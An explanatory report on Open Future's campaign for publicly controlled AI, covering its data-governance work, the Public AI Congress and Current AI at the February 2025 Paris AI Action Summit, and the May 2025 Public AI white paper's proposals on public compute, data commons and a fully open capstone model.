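# Open Future's campaign for public AI and the Paris AI Action Summit

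## Open Future and the idea of public AI before the summit

Open Future is a European think tank that works on the digital commons, meaning digital resources, such as Wikipedia, that a community shares and governs together. It campaigns for public AI, by which it means AI systems and components that are openly accessible, serve public purposes and are under some form of public control. The groundwork for this campaign had been set out in writing before France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The term used at the summit was "public interest AI", which is broader and covers AI that benefits society, whoever owns it.

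Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski founded Open Future in 2020 as a non-profit foundation under Dutch law, according to its *Press release* for the launch. The two still make up its executive board, according to its *Transparency* page. Its *People* page lists six staff across the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, including Keller as director of policy, Tarkowski as director of strategy and Zuzanna Warso as director of research.

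Open Future's work is funded by grants, including a four-year grant from Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, that ended in 2024. That year, according to Open Future's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the group and four partners won €880,000 from the European Commission to develop a repository of public domain and openly licensed works. The Commission therefore funds a group that lobbies it. A newer grant from Collaborative AI, listed in Open Future's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), supports research on how public investment, private capital and industrial lobbying shape AI in Europe.

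Open Future sees concentrated power as the main problem in AI, because too many activities depend on a handful of near-monopolists. Its remedy needs public money. Around the start of 2024, the German research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, held that no state or group of states could match what Microsoft or Google invest. Open Future replied that "without public funding, European society won't get AI that serves the public", a statement still on its page *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning and AI as public infrastructure*. Both can be right, depending on which part of an AI system is meant.

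### The AI stack and degrees of openness

Open Future and its partners divide AI systems into layers, which they call the AI stack. The fullest account is in Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), *Public AI*, a white paper that the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned and Open Future supported. The bottom layer is compute, which includes the chips, the software that runs them and the data centres that house them. The next layer is data, both the huge text and image collections for a model's first training and the smaller sets that refine it afterwards. The third layer is the models, each an architecture plus its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Applications are the top layer, and the white paper mostly omits them because they depend on all the layers below.

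Concentration is worst in compute. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and its CUDA software, which dates from 2007, ties developers to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud services through which most others rent computing power. These three companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that start-ups pay as much as 80 to 90% of their early funding back to them. Public supercomputers are far smaller and have to serve many other sciences, so even non-profit and academic projects usually end up on corporate machines. Companies that own large online platforms have the advantage in data, since they can train on material that nobody else can reach.

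Control of compute does not automatically bring lasting control of what models can do. The white paper discusses the example of DeepSeek at length. The Chinese company compressed the abilities of its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, into versions with between 1.5 and 70 billion. Within a week of R1's release, other developers had shared more than 500 derivatives. But somebody has to build the large model first, and DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips and infrastructure worth an estimated $1.6 billion.

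DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and adapt the parameters, but the company does not release the training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI made OLMo 2 fully open source by releasing its parameters, code, training data and documentation under open licences. Outsiders can therefore check what went into OLMo 2 and try to reproduce it, which is impossible with a model that is only open-weight. In May 2025, Sieker and colleagues found that very few state-of-the-art models were fully open source.

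### What makes infrastructure public

Open Future had by then worked out a definition of "public" that asks for more than openness. Krewer and Warso (2024), in *Digital Commons as Providers of Public Digital Infrastructure*, which Open Future published that November, adapted it from the economists and policy scholars David Eaves, Mariana Mazzucato and Beatriz Vasconcellos. Warso had already used it a month earlier in an essay for the AI Now Institute's *Toward Public Digital Infrastructure*. On this definition, public digital infrastructure combines:

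- public attributes, meaning that everyone can get at it, usually through open licences and interoperability;
- public functions, meaning that it serves public goals such as education or civic participation;
- public ownership, meaning that the public governs it, pays for it or produces it.

Krewer and Warso use Wikipedia as their model case. Its licence lets anyone reuse the content, its purpose is access to knowledge, volunteers write it, millions of small donations fund it, and its governance is open to participants. No state owns it, which may be why the 2025 white paper changed the third term from "ownership" to "control", which includes state ownership but does not require it.

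Openness gives a system public attributes, but not a public purpose or public control. If a company used OLMo 2 to build a tool solely to raise its own advertising revenue, the model would remain open, but the tool would advance no public goal and the public would have had no say in it. Conversely, as Sieker and colleagues point out, a closed private system can serve a public purpose. They therefore treat public control as the minimum condition for calling infrastructure public. This condition is loose, since oversight, a grant or outright ownership can each count as control, and a government could claim the label with little effort. The white paper later addressed this by grading projects on a scale, the "gradient of publicness".

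The Wikipedia model has a further difficulty with AI. Krewer and Warso find that commons do well where infrastructure needs steady human upkeep more than heavy capital. Community-run internet networks, for instance, stay small and local because they struggle to raise money. Datasets depend more on upkeep than on capital, and some models might too, but a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips, which is what Elon Musk's company xAI started with in 2024, requires heavy capital. Compute therefore needs a funder with a very large budget, and the obvious candidate is the state.

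### Three proposals from 2024

How much the state should own is the point on which three proposals from the summer and autumn of 2024 differ most.

The most extensive proposal came from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University in the United States. In a paper, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued on national security grounds for an AI stack that the government would fund, own and operate, including public data centres and cloud services. They also proposed regulating the private AI industry like a utility, with rules to stop companies from controlling several layers of the stack at once, a duty to serve all customers equally and limits on foreign ownership. They expected that a government able to build its own systems would get better prices from contractors.

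Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the most modest proposal. It was as wary of dependence on governments as on large technology companies, and proposed a mix of public, civic and commercial projects in which no single party could decide AI's future. Sieker and colleagues object that Mozilla offers no concrete way out of existing dependencies. The objection is fair, because these projects would still have to rent their chips from someone else.

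The Public AI Network took a middle position. In *Public AI* (2024), which shares its title with the Bertelsmann paper, the network called for universal access to important AI tools, public accountability and "permanent public goods" on which others could safely build. It favoured public investment at each layer of the stack and vertically integrated public utilities. It treated direct state ownership as one option among several, provided that public control was permanent. Open Future's position is closest to this one. It wants the state to direct and coordinate other actors, and it leaves the question of ownership open.

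### The data governance paper of January 2025

Open Future's last major paper before the summit was about data, the layer where a commons looks most practical. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) describes a joint project with the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software. Open Future posted it on 24 January 2025, a little over two weeks before the summit opened.

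The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had spent two years drafting a definition of open source AI and had found data the hardest part. On 10 and 11 October 2024, it and Open Future gathered about twenty people in Paris, at a venue of the software company Linagora, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. OSI's *Open Data and Open Source AI* describes their task as working out how best to govern and share data for open source AI. The participants came from Mozilla, Creative Commons, the open model group EleutherAI, the web archive Common Crawl and the African language network Masakhane, among others. One of them, Renata Avila of the Open Knowledge Foundation, now sits on Open Future's supervisory board. The participants already believed in sharing, and the paper is best read as their considered programme of proposals, which nobody tested.

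#### Must open source AI include its training data?

People in the open source movement agree that developers should at least disclose where their data came from, who holds rights in it and what restrictions apply. They disagree on whether developers must also release the data.

Those who want the definition of open AI to require the release of training data argue that nobody can properly audit, verify or replicate a model without it. They also say that a definition that makes release optional invites "open-washing", in which companies market restricted models as open. Google's Gemma, which comes without its training data, might then qualify as open.

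Opponents of a strict rule point to data that a developer cannot lawfully or ethically publish. Copyright and privacy law vary from country to country, people may not have consented to the release of their personal data, and some communities fear that companies will privatise whatever they share. On this view, a strict rule would exclude, for example, a model that hospitals trained on patient records, even if everything else about it was open.

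OSI's definition requires only information about the data. Yet in its own account of the workshop, OSI calls open datasets critical if AI is "to truly be open". Tarkowski reports the question of open datasets as unresolved. Four months later, he and his co-authors applied a stricter standard to the models they wanted public policy to produce, counting a model as fully open source only if its datasets were also open.

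#### The diagnosis

Tarkowski starts from the premise that open source developers do not have enough data to compete with the big proprietary systems. He blames weak incentives to share data and the lack of public investment and of any good way to control what happens to data after its release.

This shortage exists even though data is also abundant. Most generative models learned from the open web, which anyone can crawl, but the leading companies also hold restricted material that sets them apart. The web is also a skewed sample of human knowledge, with large gaps for the languages and cultures of poorer countries. Collections of public domain and openly licensed work are still fairly small, so a team that uses only those starts behind one that takes everything within reach, an approach a workshop participant called a "You Only Live Once" data strategy.

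Scraping on that scale has made people less willing to share. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training datasets, found a marked rise in websites that block AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should avoid. Tarkowski takes this as a sign of a wider retreat from openness. One type of file is limited evidence for that, as he partly concedes, but it fits the complaints he reports from creators and archives.

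#### How a data commons differs from published data

His answer is the data commons, a dataset or collection that a group governs together, with rules on who may use it and how. For example, a community might record its own little-documented language. If it publishes the recordings under an open licence, the largest AI companies can use them on the same terms as a local school, and owe nothing in return. In a data commons, the community could let the school and university researchers use the recordings freely, and require a company to give back any improved version of the dataset. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has written its own licence for this kind of situation, and the paper lists it as an example.

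Tarkowski sees open data as one end of a range, and still the best choice for much material. He distinguishes open data, such as OpenStreetMap; public data that anyone can view, such as the web pages in Common Crawl; data that users can obtain through a deal or by permission, such as the image collection ImageNet; and data that law or confidentiality keeps private. He would replace the old question of whether a dataset can be open with the question of how much can be shared, and with which restrictions.

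The paper describes several weaknesses. Few data trusts and data cooperatives have worked in practice, and even fewer have grown large. Gated sharing can gradually become ordinary private ownership. If many people opt out of a dataset, what remains may no longer represent the population it came from. The open source movement succeeded with a few simple, standard licences, and Tarkowski admits that data commons have nothing comparable yet.

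#### The recommendations

The paper asks AI developers to work with the libraries, archives and communities that look after data, and to stop treating every collection as raw material. Its specific proposals fall into six areas:

- Data preparation. Curators should document where data came from, anonymise it where needed and label it before release, since repairs afterwards cost trust.
- Preference signals and licensing. Rights holders and whole communities need a finer vocabulary than robots.txt offers, one that separates AI training from other kinds of crawling. How to enforce such signals is unclear.
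- Stewardship. Institutions should take charge of maintaining data and arranging access to it, and collective bodies could bring claims against users who break the terms.
- Environmental sustainability. Shared web archives reduce duplicate crawling. The participants had few other ideas here.
- Reciprocity. Options include levies, taxes and compulsory licences with payment, with exceptions for non-profits, research and community projects. Older "share-alike" licences may not help, because it is doubtful that their terms still bind once training has turned the data into parameters.
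- Public policy. Governments should buy new open datasets, make public-sector data ready for AI use, demand more transparency about training data and archive public web content before it disappears.

The workshop spent most of its time on what developers and curators could do themselves, and chose the policy measures for their importance and chances of success. None of the measures includes a budget or specifies a government that should act first, which makes it hard to judge later commitments against them.

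## The Paris summit of February 2025: the Public AI Congress and Current AI

Governments that could fund such proposals met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the AI Action Summit, the third in a series. The first two, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, had concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. France moved away from that focus and promoted open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit*, a blog post by a member of the summit's steering committee.

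Public interest AI became one of the summit's five themes, alongside the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, says the theme aimed to "define, build and deliver critical open public infrastructure for the global AI sector". That is close to Open Future's own language, but the theme's name varied. It appears as "Public Service AI" in the English version of the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page. More than 800 people from public bodies, companies, research and NGOs had taken part in contact groups since the summer of 2024, so it is hard to isolate what any single think tank contributed.

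More than sixty countries, including China, India and Germany, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to Caribou's *Where are all the people?*. In the English text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories say they have "launched concrete actions to advance the public interest" and favour solutions "focusing on open AI models". The French text, available from the Gendarmerie nationale, adds that founding members had launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support public and private initiatives and make them less fragmented. That platform is presumably Current AI. Because it covers both public and private projects, the broad term "public interest AI" suits it better than Open Future's "public AI", which requires public control.

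### The Public AI Congress

Open Future's only documented involvement in the summit was as one of the organisers of the Public AI Congress, an official ninety-minute side event on the afternoon of 11 February. Open Future's running list of its work on public AI has no entry on the summit or on Current AI. This is weak evidence that it had no further involvement, because the list also omits the data governance paper of January 2025.

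The Public AI Network, whose 2024 proposal came closest to Open Future's position, ran the Congress. According to the programme, Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025), the network is a collaboration of seven organisations:

- Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute
- Stichting Internet Archive, a Dutch foundation linked to the online library
- Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute
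- the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group
- Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group
- Metagov, a research group on the governance of online communities
- Open Future.

Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House was to chair the meeting. Most of the speakers ran or represented publicly backed projects. Marta Villegas leads the language technology unit of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which had recently released Alia, a Spanish-language model. Adriana Groh heads Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds maintenance of widely used open source software. Magnus Sahlgren came from AI Sweden, Alexander Ilic from the AI centre of ETH Zurich, and Petri Myllymäki from the Ellis Institute in Finland. The other listed speakers were Brandon Jackson and Joshua Tan of Metagov, and the list included nobody from Open Future.

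The organisers wanted these people to compare what had worked, then discuss their shared problems at a roundtable. They hoped to find common projects "across the entire stack, from compute and data to models and auditing". The Congress was invitation-only because of "the strategic nature of the discussions" and the small room, according to Public AI Network's registration page, *Public AI Congress Waitlist*. The places ran out beforehand. No ministers were among the speakers, so the Congress looks more like a working meeting of people who build public AI than an attempt to lobby the summit.

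Its clearest links are to the campaign's next publication, the white paper that Bertelsmann Stiftung published in May 2025. The paper lists Jackson as a reviewer, along with colleagues of Villegas and Groh (Sieker et al.).

### Current AI at its launch

Macron launched Current AI on the same day. Its founders described it as a global partnership for public interest AI, with an initial investment of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years, in the press release Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). It was to make grants and develop large projects with its partners. A second version of the release from Current AI omits the target but gives the full list of backers:

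- Core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, and four philanthropic organisations, namely the AI Collaborative, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.
- Country partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland.
- Supporters: the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the grocery delivery company Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation, and the AI start-ups Pleias and Sakana AI.

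Eleven "champions" also lent their names, among them Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. The two versions give different numbers of governments that had committed before the summit: eight in one and ten in the other. Eight matches the list if France is counted separately. Current AI did not break down the $400 million by funder, so the release does not show how much was public money.

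Martin Tisné founded Current AI while he held posts in both government and philanthropy. As France's special envoy for public interest AI, he was responsible for that theme at the summit, and Current AI was its chief product. He was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and one of Current AI's main funders. Having both roles may explain how he assembled so many backers in time for the summit.

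Current AI set itself three areas of work. Under "data", it promised wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. "Openness" covered open standards and tools that others could use and adapt. "Accountability" covered transparency, auditing and public engagement, including ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects.

Tisné explained the reasoning to the journalist Jeremy Kahn before the launch. Tisné sees data, not computing power, as the bottleneck for public goods in AI (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Much of the data that could help cure diseases or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data but do not make it easy to use, and they could create other datasets that companies cannot, provided they protect privacy. Tisné also wanted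 to support smaller models for specific uses, since they are easier to deploy safely and take less energy to train and run.

### Current AI against the public AI proposals

Open Future and its partners published their full list of requests in the white paper in May 2025, three months after Current AI launched. Comparing the two programmes can show where they agreed, but not that Current AI was a response to the white paper.

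They agreed most on data. In a summary of their case written for the OECD's AI policy site, Sieker and colleagues ask for high-quality datasets built specifically for AI training, with priority given to filling the gaps in most of the world's languages. Current AI's emphasis on local relevance and linguistic diversity fits this well. Pleias, one of Current AI's supporters, had coordinated Common Corpus, a large collection of openly usable text for training models. Open Future had welcomed its release.

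But the white paper, like the January data governance paper, also calls for data commons. Current AI promised wider access, but its release includes no terms for who would govern the data or what commercial users would owe. This omission matters more than it would in a purely public fund because Google is one of the core partners.

Current AI's plans for models only partly match the white paper's. The white paper calls for a set of small specialised models and at least one "capstone model", a permanently open and democratically governed model near the frontier of capability. Tisné offered support for small models and for what he called a "resilient open source AI ecosystem", but the plan did not include a capstone model. Current AI's initial budget could hardly have paid for one that kept up with commercial laboratories, since DeepSeek's infrastructure alone was worth about four times that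 budget.

The two programmes differed most on computing power. Public compute for open source developers and researchers is one of the white paper's three core recommendations. Macron promised that Current AI would give its partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power", but none of its three areas of work covered compute, and Tisné had said he did not see compute as the bottleneck.

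He had a reasonable case. A few hundred million dollars can pay for many datasets that would otherwise not exist, but it buys very little in the market for chips and data centres. Developers can also adapt existing open models, though they have no guarantee that companies will keep releasing new ones. Data can make those models more useful for public purposes, but it doesn't give the public any control over the supply of models.

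Current AI might have met the condition of public control on a loose reading, under which public money is enough, because the French government was one of its core partners. Sieker and colleagues also want democratic control, with ways for people to decide collectively and hold those in charge to account. At launch, Current AI did not announce how its board would be chosen, how votes would be shared among funders or what say the public would have in its grants. Its "accountability" work was about AI systems in general. The launch documents support the label "public interest AI", but they do not show that Current AI was public AI in Open Future's sense.

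### The larger sums for computing power

Governments did commit to computing power that week, through other programmes and on a different scale. On 11 February, the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025) announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training the most advanced models. On the eve of the summit, Macron had announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and claimed that, relative to the size of the economy, this rivalled Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project. Most of the money was to come from private investors around the world, according to The European Correspondent's *Artificial intelligence's new eldorado* (2025).

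Current AI's $400 million was worth about €387 million at the time, according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The French total was roughly 280 times as large, and InvestAI was more than 500 times as large. The gigafactory money alone was about fifty times Current AI's starting fund. These figures are not equivalent, since mobilising €200 billion largely means persuading others to invest, but the difference in scale is clear.

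This could be seen as a sensible division of labour, with Current AI paying for data and tools while states and investors paid for machines, but it would meet Open Future's request for compute only if the machines came with public conditions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the gigafactories would "enable AI entrepreneurs to innovate and scale up", an industrial aim. Sieker and colleagues complain that governments tend to treat computing capacity as an end in itself and rarely tie it to public value. They think more data centres could even strengthen the dominant suppliers.

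### Reactions to the summit

Campaigners for openness were mostly pleased. Mozilla, which had made its own proposal for public AI in 2024, saw "a real turning point" in the announcements and noted that both Modi and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had supported open source. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* lists as good news Current AI, the French €109 billion and ROOST, a new non-profit that makes AI safety tools openly available. Counting the €109 billion as progress for public AI is generous, because most of the money was to come from private investors.

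Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open content licences, took part officially and spoke on a panel about international AI governance. It was hopeful but somewhat cautious about Current AI, as the brackets in the title *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact* (Creative Commons, 2025) suggest. Staff of both Mozilla and Creative Commons had helped to write the January data governance paper, according to the acknowledgements in Open Future (2025), so their liking for a fund centred on data is unsurprising.

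The consultancy Public Digital went further and called the creation of Current AI and ROOST the summit's "most far reaching outcome". Public Digital (2025) argued that countries can do much of their AI work alone but need one another for regulation and data sharing, and therefore need new institutions. The writer belonged to Macron's Global Tech Thinkers group, so was not a detached observer.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, strongly supported the French effort to build an open and decentralised alternative, but doubted that the summit had addressed the main obstacle. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they feared the effort would fail unless governments were equally willing to confront a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They expected a public agenda for AI to grow better outside the summit at the Grand Palais than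 inside it.

Abeba Birhane, a researcher on AI accountability, also saw progress in the wider range of participants and topics, but argued in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* that the summit had overlooked the links between AI and market concentration, corporate power, state surveillance and the military. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch was harsher. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, it regarded the summit as a missed chance to argue that governments should back targeted, less wasteful systems and stop applauding ever larger models from a handful of companies.

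The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which had helped prepare the summit as a member of the working group on public interest AI, was also critical. It complained that the summit had largely reduced public interest AI to data infrastructure for small and medium-sized companies, and thought that the organisers had undervalued public participation.

The complaint about market concentration needs qualifying, because the declaration does mention the subject. Its signatories undertook to create good conditions for innovation while "avoiding market concentration" (translated from the French). Tisné also told Kahn that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms or spread it through open models. His remedy was openness, which the critics doubted would be enough, and the launch gave them good reason for doubt. None of Current AI's three areas of work would directly reduce the largest companies'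 control over chips and cloud services, and the partnership is badly placed to challenge that control because Google is one of its core backers.

### Credit for Current AI

No account of the launch considered here credits Open Future with shaping Current AI. Open Future does not appear in the press release's long list of partners, supporters and champions, in Kahn's article, or in the announcement by the MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner. In the white paper, Sieker and colleagues discuss the partnership in one sentence and claim no part in it. They describe it as an attempt to coordinate public interest AI worldwide, mention it alongside other people's ideas such as a "CERN for AI", and cite the French presidency as their source.

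*Data Commons Can Save Open AI* (2025), an article promoting the joint data work of Open Future and the Open Source Initiative, likewise says that Current AI's focus on data sharing "creates an opportunity" to build an ecosystem of data commons. The New Stack published it in May, on the same day as the white paper's announcement.

Open Future's annual report for 2025 lists a funder called "Collaborative AI", which is probably Tisné's AI Collaborative. If so, a core partner of Current AI has paid for some of Open Future's research, but the grant is not evidence that Open Future helped design the partnership.

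## The May 2025 white paper: what Open Future and its partners proposed

The white paper *Public AI*, the campaign's fullest programme, appeared on 20 May 2025, three months after the summit. Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned it, and Felix Sieker, a project manager at the foundation, was its first author. His co-authors were Alek Tarkowski of Open Future; Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes openly shared software and data; and Cailean Osborne of the Oxford Internet Institute.

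Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025) is written for policymakers and funders and makes three core recommendations. Governments should strengthen fully open source models and the software around them, provide public compute for developing and using such models, and invest in people with the skills to do both. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance* describes the aim as a "rebalancing of power" rather than a rejection of private innovation.

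More than fifty people attended the white paper's launch webinar, according to Open Future's *Online Event on Public AI* (2025). Two of the three guest speakers, Luca Cominassi and Albert Cañigueral, had reviewed the draft, and the third, Renata Avila, now sits on Open Future's supervisory board. Avila thought taxpayers would need a convincing story about public AI, and compared it to public education, which was once a privilege of the elite. Cominassi and Cañigueral wanted public administrations to be among the first users of public AI.

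### The gradient of publicness

Few projects, if any, fully met the white paper's definition of public AI, mostly because governments own so little compute. Sieker and colleagues therefore graded projects on a six-level scale, the gradient of publicness. They adapted the idea from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who had graded how openly developers release their models. Each level of their scale has a rating for public attributes (roughly, openness), public functions and public control. Policymakers can use the scale to see where a project stands and what would make it more public.

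| Level | Type of project | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies share openly | PyTorch | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Commercial infrastructure with a public purpose | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | EU AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Publicly provided components | Common Voice | High | Moderate to high | High |
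| 5 | Full stack on commercial compute | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for compute |
| 6 | Full stack on public compute | Alia | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

PyTorch is a software library for building neural networks. Meta made it open source and still plays a leading role, although the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Hugging Face is a company, but much of the open source AI community shares models and datasets there. The AI Factories are supercomputers for start-ups and researchers, which the EU finances with public and private money. Their public attributes are "unclear" because they depend on the rules for access. Common Voice is Mozilla's platform for sharing voice recordings for AI training. Alia is a model that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed on its own machine, MareNostrum 5, and it covers Spanish and four other official languages of Spain.

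The order of the levels is odd. Public control is supposed to separate strong publicness from weak, yet OLMo, at level 5, has a lower rating for control than Common Voice at level 4 or the AI Factories at level 3. Common Voice does at least as well as Alia on all three ratings but ranks two levels below it. Projects reach the top two levels by covering the whole stack. Sieker and colleagues defend this by arguing that the layers reinforce one another, so that a public dataset, for instance, has more effect when there is also a public model. That is plausible, but a government that moved up from level 4 to level 5 could end up with less control than before.

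Sieker and colleagues also give no method for assigning the ratings. They rate Common Voice "high" for public control even though Mozilla, a non-profit, runs it. They do not rate capability, so a government cannot tell from the scale whether a level 6 model is good enough to use. They describe level 6 as free from commercial dependencies, but write elsewhere that even states with huge data centres of their own would rely on Nvidia's chips.

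### Where OLMo belongs

OLMo is at level 5 because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) worked with Google to train the model on Google's Augusta cluster and offer it through Google's cloud. In their policy chapter, however, Sieker and colleagues use OLMo as an example of what public computing can achieve, and write that Ai2 trained it on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to the EU's EuroHPC programme.

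The two descriptions fit different versions of OLMo. Groeneveld and colleagues' *OLMo* (2024) reports that Ai2 used LUMI and a commercial cluster from MosaicML for the first version. For OLMo 2, it used Augusta and another commercial cluster, run by Cirrascale, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). On the white paper's scale, the first OLMo would fall between levels 5 and 6, and OLMo 2 would be at level 5.

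Ai2's flagship project thus relied less on public compute as it advanced, a change the white paper does not discuss. One period on a public supercomputer did not keep the project on public machines, which supports the paper's recommendation that governments keep expanding and upgrading public capacity so that open developers can continue using it.

### Compute with conditions

Governments can try to end their dependence on commercial compute by spending on the same scale as the companies, or they can accept it and seek independence in models and applications instead. Sieker and colleagues lean towards the second option because dependence on hardware is so hard to escape. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs roughly €350 million. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had 90% of the market for advanced logic chips in 2024. Most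 countries have almost no chance of bringing that production home soon, so the white paper recommends partnerships with companies. Sieker and colleagues expect most public compute projects to end up in the middle of the gradient.

Within those limits, Sieker and colleagues want governments to guarantee enough compute for fully open source projects. They also want more compute for universities, partly because researchers who cannot get chips leave for corporate laboratories. Third, they want countries, especially democracies, to cooperate. They think that governments too often treat compute as a national asset, and that governments working separately will duplicate one another's work and fall short of the necessary scale.

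The white paper proposes "conditional computing", the principle that public investment in compute should come with rules on how people use it. This is meant to distinguish its proposals from ordinary industrial policy. A government might, for example, reserve time on a supercomputer for developers who publish their models and data. The white paper contains no draft rules of this kind, which leaves the hardest choices to governments, such as how to make the rules strict enough to matter without driving away the start-ups that the AI Factories are supposed to serve.

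Sieker and colleagues also want governments to survey how much computing power different institutions need before starting any very large project, since many can manage with little. They had no estimate of these needs, so they did not put a price on their compute pathway.

### Data and the risk of extraction

Public compute projects depend on their suppliers. The main danger for public data is that, after its release, companies profit from it and give nothing back. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, already faces rising costs from AI companies' crawlers.

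For material that can be fully open, the white paper recommends funding datasets as digital public goods and building them for AI training from the start. Earlier open data policy mostly aimed to release as much data as possible. Sieker and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project and NASA's Earthdata platform as proof that open scientific data is beneficial. They also want to look beyond the huge text collections used in a model's first training, because developers increasingly need worked examples of tasks, specialist material from fields such as health, and benchmarks for testing models. Much of this cannot be scraped from the web.

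Sensitive data and data that is expensive to maintain would go into public data commons. The principle is the same as in Tarkowski's January 2025 paper, but the white paper adds dedicated public institutions that would host the data, act as trusted intermediaries and decide who gets access, under democratic control. Sieker and colleagues also want companies to open their own datasets, at least to researchers.

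In *A data pathway to building public AI*, a talk for the Open Source Initiative about the white paper, Tarkowski argued that developers of public and open source models should be the main users of shared data. Otherwise, either the benefits would go mostly to large companies, which can already use the data, or curators would have to restrict access so heavily that the data lost much of its public value. By this reasoning, the lack of a large public model was a serious gap in Current AI's launch plan.

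### The capstone model and smaller models

Because so few capable models are fully open, many smaller teams adapt models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek that they cannot fully inspect. To address this, the white paper proposes the capstone model, which would stay both fully open and near the frontier.

Developers could build other models from the capstone model by fine-tuning it for a particular task or distilling it, which means training a small model to imitate it. Researchers could study the capstone model in full. Sieker and colleagues allow for several capstone models, and they care more about open source standards than about which country a model comes from. They also want public funding to cover both the cost of training and the computing power a model uses whenever it answers a question, known as inference.

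The small models would serve needs that commercial laboratories neglect. AI Singapore's SEA-LION covers eleven languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. The Catalan government supports AINA, a project for models in Catalan, and the Polish grassroots group Spichlerz built the language model Bielik. Small teams can evidently fill such gaps, but Sieker and colleagues find that they usually lack the resources to maintain their models or put them to wide use. The capstone model alone would not solve this problem, so the white paper also recommends funding practical applications.

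The white paper also makes recommendations on research and software. Sieker and colleagues want public research into model designs that need less computing power, because the computing demands of current designs are the root of the dependence on cloud companies. A breakthrough would do more for public AI than any single data centre, but no one can predict when one will come. Software is a safer investment. France's AI strategy committed €32 million to scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, and related tools. That is a small sum for AI, and such software benefits every open project.

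Sieker and colleagues don't say how governments should divide their money between a capstone model and the smaller ones. They leave this to a later analysis of costs and public needs.

### The orchestrating institution

Coordinating so many projects would be the job of an "orchestrating institution", a public body that directs a decentralised network of laboratories, agencies and communities without owning all of them. Sieker and colleagues think a network of institutions is more likely than a single one. They mention several blueprints:

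- a "BBC for AI", which Brandon Jackson proposed for Britain in a piece for Chatham House, to give everyone access to powerful and responsibly built AI
- a "CERN for AI", from the think tank Center for Future Generations, with its own research staff and a broad mandate to work with universities and industry
- a European venture that would take Airbus and the Galileo satellite system as its models
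- Current AI, in the white paper's only sentence about it.

The white paper deliberately does not prescribe a model, so it does not assess any of these candidates. Current AI was a doubtful candidate under the paper's criteria, which call for a public institution, because two of Current AI's core partners were companies.

In his later talk, Tarkowski said the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan lacked, among other things, an orchestrating institution and a stronger commitment to a capstone model. Current AI already existed by then, so he apparently did not think it filled the orchestrating role in Europe.

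### Can a public model stay near the frontier?

The capstone model is the most ambitious part of the programme and the hardest to defend. Sieker and colleagues write that public policy should not create infrastructure to compete with commercial systems, and that a race to build the largest and most capable models is neither realistic nor sustainable. But they also want at least one open model with capabilities "comparable to the state-of-the-art". Elsewhere they ask only that the model be near the frontier, or be built with that aim. They do not say how far behind it could fall, in months or on any test, and still count as a capstone.

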